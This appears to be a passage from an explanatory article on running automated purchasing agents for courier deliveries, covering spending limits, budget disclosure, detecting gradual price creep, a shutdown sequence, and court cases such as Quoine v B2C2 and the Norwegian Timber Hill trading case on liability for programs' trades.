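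A payment system can enforce a spending limit perfectly even when the limit is wrong. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact limit and reject any limit above the one the user gave. A company would be safer still if a person entered the limit and the agent never proposed one.

### A limit doesn't make the price good

If the agent makes a first offer of $10 on all 800 deliveries, it spends $8,000 instead of the usual $6,400, and the company loses $1,600. No payment fails, and the agent stays within every limit in the first table because the purchases come at a normal pace and go to approved couriers.

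Limits also don't correct bad decisions, as the betting tests with a maximum stake showed. A higher limit may even make an agent bargain less, as some language-model buyers did when they had larger budgets.

The company can add a second, lower limit based on the usual price. For example, it could let the agent pay up to $9 on its own and require a person's approval between $9 and $10. If one delivery in ten needs more than $9, that person would review about 80 requests a month. An $8 threshold might produce several hundred, and people who have to approve that many are likely to stop reading them.

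### Should sellers know the limit?

A known limit can become the price sellers ask. After Uber capped the surge fee at Reagan National Airport, for instance, the fee kept returning to about the cap.

A small example shows what a buyer loses and gains by disclosing its ceiling. Suppose the only courier has a cost of $4 and names a single price. The courier knows that buyers' ceilings are spread evenly between $6 and $14. If the courier can't see a buyer's ceiling, its most profitable price is $9, which five buyers in eight will accept. If it can see the ceiling, its most profitable price is the ceiling itself.

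| Buyer's ceiling | Ceiling hidden | Ceiling disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | No deal | Pays $7 |
| $10 | Pays $9 | Pays $10 |
| $13 | Pays $9 | Pays $13 |

Buyers gain an average of $1.56 when they hide their ceilings and nothing when they disclose them. But disclosure gets every job filled, compared with 63% when ceilings are hidden, and raises the courier's average profit from $3.13 to $6. A buyer who badly needs the job done might choose to disclose, though most would do better to keep the ceiling private.

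Disclosing the budget costs the buyer little when couriers compete on price. If a second courier has a cost of $6 and the two openly undercut each other, the price settles at about $6 even if both know that the buyer can pay $10. Disclosure also saves time by deterring couriers who want more than $10.

Some sellers need to know the most a buyer can pay before they start. A company that charges for computing time, for example, can't predict exactly how much a task will use, so it wants to know that the buyer can cover the bill. The buyer can limit the risk of being overcharged by authorising a small amount for each task and checking the charge against a record of what the task used.

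A published limit can also stop couriers from holding out if it is the company's binding last offer. The company should keep its higher ceiling private. For example, it could announce and enforce a limit of $8, keep a private ceiling of $10, and call an employee if nobody accepts $8.

Hiding a limit in the payment system doesn't help if the agent reveals it in conversation. The software that sends the agent's messages can block any that contain the limit, unless the agent is offering that amount. Sellers may also work out a hidden limit if they can keep trying different prices, so a blocked payment should end the sale, and the error message shouldn't mention the limit.

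### What it costs to set limits too low

A ceiling that is slightly too low does little damage, because it blocks only the least profitable deals. Suppose 100 of the 800 deliveries need prices between $8 and $10, averaging $9. With an $8 ceiling, employees make those 100 deliveries for $10 each, which costs the company about $100 a month more than buying them would.

An hourly limit is less selective because it blocks every purchase after the money runs out. If ten $8 deliveries come up in one busy hour, a $50 limit allows the first six and blocks the last four, even if those four matter most. Employees are also likely to be busy then, so a missed delivery could cost much more than $10.

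The company can compare the cost of blocking good deliveries with the extra loss a higher limit would allow. Suppose the $50 limit blocks 40 deliveries a month that would each have saved the company $2, which costs it $80 a month. Raising the limit to $100 avoids this cost but adds $600 to the loss from a fault that runs unnoticed for 12 hours. If such a fault happens once every two years, the higher limit costs $25 a month on average and is the better choice. If it happens twice a year, the higher limit costs $100 a month and the lower limit is better.

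The limit can vary by time of day. The company could allow $100 an hour in the afternoon and nothing at night, when it never orders deliveries. This would remove most of the overnight risk without blocking any useful purchases.

Low limits can harm sellers too. Dakota, a payment company, has a system that caps the amount and number of payments over a period. It warns that an agent may schedule a payment that exceeds its remaining allowance. The system then refuses the payment on the due date, perhaps days later, and the payee goes unpaid without any earlier warning. Dakota tells developers to check the remaining allowance before scheduling a payment. The delivery agent must check before it makes an offer, while it can still ask a person for more money or give the job to an employee.

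## Spotting a runaway, stopping it and dealing with the loss

Spending limits catch an agent that spends too much or too fast, but prices can rise slowly for months without reaching any limit. Suppose a company's agent offers couriers $6 for a delivery, $7.50 after five minutes and $10 after ten. The ceiling is again $10, the cost of using an employee. The table compares a normal month with one six months later, when couriers have learned to wait but their costs haven't changed.

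| | Normal month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs taken at $6 | 600 | 300 |
| Jobs taken at $7.50 | 300 | 300 |
| Jobs taken at $10 | 100 | 400 |
| Average price | $6.85 | $8.05 |
| Raises per deal | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The average price has risen by 17.5%, and the company's average gain per delivery has fallen by 38%, from $3.15 to $1.95. But couriers complete every job, and no offer exceeds the ceiling.

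### What to watch

The first three numbers to track are the share of deals closed at the first offer, the number of raises per deal and the share closed at the ceiling. Here the first-offer share halves and the ceiling share quadruples, so both are much clearer warning signs than the average price.

The owner should compare current prices with those from a fixed period when prices were healthy, not with the previous month's. If 50 more jobs out of 1,000 move from $6 to $10 each month, the average price rises by only 20 cents a month, or about 3%, which would never set off an alarm for a 10% monthly rise.

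In the first of those months, the first-offer share falls from 60% to 55%. With 1,000 jobs, chance alone would usually move the share by no more than three points, so the fall is worth investigating. With only 50, chance could move it by 14 points, so the owner would need to wait for more data.

The figures should include unfilled jobs too. Suppose couriers refuse even $10 for 200 of the jobs in the second column, and employees make those deliveries instead. The average price paid to couriers drops to $7.56, which looks like an improvement, but the company still spends an average of $8.05 across all deliveries.

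The fourth thing to watch is whether refusals cluster around certain counterparties or times. Couriers refused 400 first offers in the normal month and 700 in the later one. If six couriers account for 250 of the extra 300 refusals, and they used to accept $6 for the same routes, higher petrol prices are a poor explanation because they would affect everyone. Refusals that cluster when few couriers are on duty also suggest that couriers are holding out for a higher offer, since waiting is safest then. But all the couriers can learn to wait, so evenly spread refusals don't rule out holding out.

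The Oslo stock exchange found a cluster of this kind in 2007 and 2008, when traders were exploiting a program run by the broker Timber Hill. Falkenberg Kjøde (2010) reports in *Robotsaken* that three shares had unusual price swings. Only three of the exchange's member firms were involved in all the cases, and in most cases they accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading. This narrowed the search, but a member firm may trade for many customers. A buyer who deals with courier companies would likewise need records for individual couriers.

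### Switching raises off for some jobs

The four measures can show that couriers have become more expensive, but a controlled test can help establish whether the couriers' own costs have risen. Of the next 1,000 jobs, the company picks 200 at random and keeps their offer at $6 for the full 15 minutes. The other 800 get the usual raises. If no courier accepts a job within 15 minutes, an employee makes the delivery at a cost of $10.

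The next table shows two possible results, using invented figures.

| | Raises on | Raises off, if refusals reflect real costs | Raises off, if many couriers were waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that couriers complete | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Average cost, including employees | $8.05 | $8.80 | $7.80 |

If couriers still take only 30% of the jobs at $6, most of them probably need more money and the raises are worth paying. If they take 55%, many of the earlier refusals weren't about cost. Dropping the raises saves the company money if couriers take more than about 49% of the jobs at $6 and employees have time for the rest.

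With 200 test jobs, a result of 55% has a margin of error of about seven points. That is precise enough to rule out 30%, but not to be sure the true figure is above 49%. The company would need a longer test before abandoning raises to save money.

The company can check whether couriers who accepted the $6 offer late had opened the posting earlier or had only just come on duty. A courier who opened it in the first minute and accepted soon after the usual raise didn't come was probably waiting for that raise.

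**Couriers may notice the test.** This can distort the result in at least three ways:

- If they learn that one job in five never gets a raise, waiting becomes riskier on every job. More of them then accept $6 in both groups, and the comparison misses part of the saving.
- If they can tell which jobs are in the test, they may skip those and wait for jobs with raises. They might have accepted $6 if no job offered a raise.
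- A courier company that knows the purpose of the test may refuse the fixed offers to convince the buyer that raises are necessary.

All three make raises look more useful than they are, so a result in favour of switching raises off is more believable than a result in favour of keeping them. But a short test can also make switching them off look better than it is, because couriers may accept $6 for a few weeks and then leave for a better-paying buyer.

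The company can reduce the first two problems by switching raises off for whole districts whose couriers rarely overlap. But ten districts give only ten units to compare, however many jobs each has, so the result will be less precise.

### The order in which to stop

Surveillance alarms are of little use unless someone has to act on them. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment on the Timber Hill trades, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the exchange's surveillance system set off several automatic alarms between December 2007 and March 2008. Staff discussed the pattern several times and assigned somebody to it in February. They halted trading in one of the shares on 14 March, when its price became extremely unstable.

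The owner of an automated buyer should name somebody who can stop it without asking for permission, and should decide the order of the steps beforehand:

1. **Freeze raises.** The program that posts offers keeps each one at its current price. A false alarm at this stage costs only a few late deliveries, so the freeze can be automatic.
2. **Freeze payments.** The company withdraws all open offers, stops the agent from posting new ones and only then blocks payments, so that no courier accepts a job while payments are blocked.
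3. **Reconcile what was bought.** Staff match every parcel with the accepted offers, payments and completed trips. If 80 parcels have 110 accepted offers, up to 30 couriers may be making unnecessary trips, and the company should contact them before they set out. The records should come from the marketplace and the bank, since the agent's own log may be wrong. Staff can then release the payments that the company owes.
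4. **Find the cause.** Staff save the logs, settings and model version before changing anything. They then replay the events with a dummy account. Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing working code while its program was still trading.
5. **Restart at a lower offer.** The agent goes back to $6, with raises off and a small hourly limit, for the first 50 jobs. Restarting at $10 would let couriers keep the price that the runaway produced.

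Couriers who have got used to $10 may refuse $6 at first. The company can use employees in the meantime, and gradually resume raising its offers if the evidence suggests costs really have risen.

### An exchange that tried to cancel 13 trades

Once the agent has stopped, the owner may want the money back. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether a mistake can undo a deal that two programs made without any person knowing about it.

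Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which are standing offers to buy and sell that help other people trade. The program that placed these orders copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software used those orders to calculate whether customers could repay their loans, and it wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, with no upper limit, taking more and more expensive offers.

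Some of those offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. When its program found too few orders to calculate a price, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. The software didn't check whether the customers had the money, and it spent some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one who had about 13.5.

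Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The judges ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract, under which completed orders were irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that the notice wasn't part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority decided it was the programmer's, because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input.

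The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. Anything he learned before the trades would also count. A seller who notices that a buyer's system is faulty and leaves a program running to profit from it could therefore lose the protection that B2C2 received.

B2C2's programmer had set the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm in unusual conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he didn't know about the fault at Quoine. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. The trades therefore stood, and the court left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

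Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2's programmer emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, people who trade by computer don't accept the risk of every absurd result. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results.

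Mance's test would better protect against a price 250 times too high, but it wouldn't help the company that pays $8.05 instead of $6.85. A reasonable courier could easily think $10 was a fair price for a delivery.

It is also unclear how the majority's test would apply to a language-model agent. Such an agent can respond differently to the same message, and nobody writes its offers in advance, so its developers' intentions may reveal little about a particular deal. The trial judge expected the law to develop for programs of that kind.

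### The traders who learned how Timber Hill moved its prices

Counterparties can also exploit a program on purpose. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby (named in Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*), independently noticed a weakness in Timber Hill's program, which offered to buy and sell shares that few other people traded. Each time a trader bought shares from it, the program raised both its buying and selling prices, no matter how few shares the trader had bought.

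In an invented example of how counterparties could profit, the program sells at 101 kroner, buys at 99, and moves both prices by one krone after every trade.

1. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101 kroner. The program's prices rise to 102 and 100.
2. The trader buys ten shares at a time, at 102, 103, 104 and 105 kroner. The program now buys at 104.
3. The trader sells 520 shares back at 104 kroner. The program lowers its price, and the trader sells the other 520 at 103.

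The trader has spent 105,140 kroner and received 107,640, a profit of 2,500 before fees. The 40 extra shares cost little but raised the price of all the rest. An automated buyer has a similar weakness if it raises its offers as much after a small job is refused as after a large one. A courier company could then refuse a few small jobs to increase the pay for a large one.

The two men made about 400,000 kroner before fees, in 72 episodes. In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted them of market manipulation, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and ordered them to give up 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the prosecution's appeal by three votes to two.

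All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban because they sent misleading signals and created artificial prices. But the majority held, with some doubt, that the law wasn't meant to punish this conduct. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Summaries* explains that the majority gave weight to evidence that the market generally accepted such trading and that the men had acted openly and given no false information. These judges also noted that the trades had little potential to harm the wider market. A firm might reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it.

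The two dissenting judges replied that the men had created artificial prices only to make money from them. A human trader would soon have stopped making these losing trades, but the program continued for months. In their view, the men should have reported the weakness to the regulator.

This was a criminal case, so it doesn't settle whether Timber Hill could have recovered its losses in a civil claim. It also doesn't make every trick legal, since the majority relied on the men's openness and the small scale of their trades. But it shows that the criminal law may not protect the owner of a predictable program.

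### Who has to pay for an AI agent's purchase?

The owner of an automated buyer usually bears the loss, although few rules deal with the question directly. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the UN's trade law commission wrote as a template for national laws, attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result isn't enough by itself to change this, though a separate article covers unexpected actions. The template has no legal force until a country adopts it.

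In the **United States**, a federal law already recognises contracts that "electronic agents" help to make, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that courts must decide when an action meets that condition. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* expects courts to apply such laws to AI agents but warns retailers not to assume that they can enforce every purchase. A retailer may struggle to prove afterwards what the buyer had authorised.

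In **England**, an AI system can't be a party to a contract, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its purchase binds the owner if it acts within its actual authority (what the owner allowed it to do) or its apparent authority (what the owner led the other side to believe it was allowed to do).

Suppose a company privately tells its agent to pay no more than $10, but the agent offers $14 and a courier accepts. The courier had no way of knowing about the limit, so the company would probably have to pay the $14. If the agent offered $1,400 for the same delivery, the company could argue more convincingly that the courier must have known it was a mistake.

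This applies general principles rather than a settled rule for AI agents. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the position of consumers' shopping agents under UK law uncertain and untested. The UK competition regulator's March 2026 guidance, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), covers agents that businesses use with their customers. It holds a business responsible if its agent breaks the law, but it isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It also doesn't settle when a buyer can get out of a bad purchase.

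Blaming the software is unlikely to work. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*.

An owner who has to pay the courier may still have a claim against the agent's supplier. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, examines who is liable for harm that nobody intended. They expect contracts to remain the main way of dividing such losses between suppliers and customers, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Where a contract provides no remedy, the injured party would probably have to prove negligence.

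Owners should therefore agree on the terms before the agent starts buying. A contract with a courier company could let either side cancel, within 24 hours, any job priced at more than twice an agreed rate. The two sides should also agree on who pays for duplicate orders. Quoine's experience suggests putting the right to cancel in the contract, not in a notice on a website. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for deals between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

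Going to court makes little sense for most small overpayments. If 400 couriers each received $10 instead of $6, the company would have to pursue 400 people to recover $1,600. Its best chance may be a refund from a platform whose fault caused the spending. The company should keep records of its normal prices and volumes, because Meta asked advertisers for these when they sought compensation for a fault that made its system overspend.
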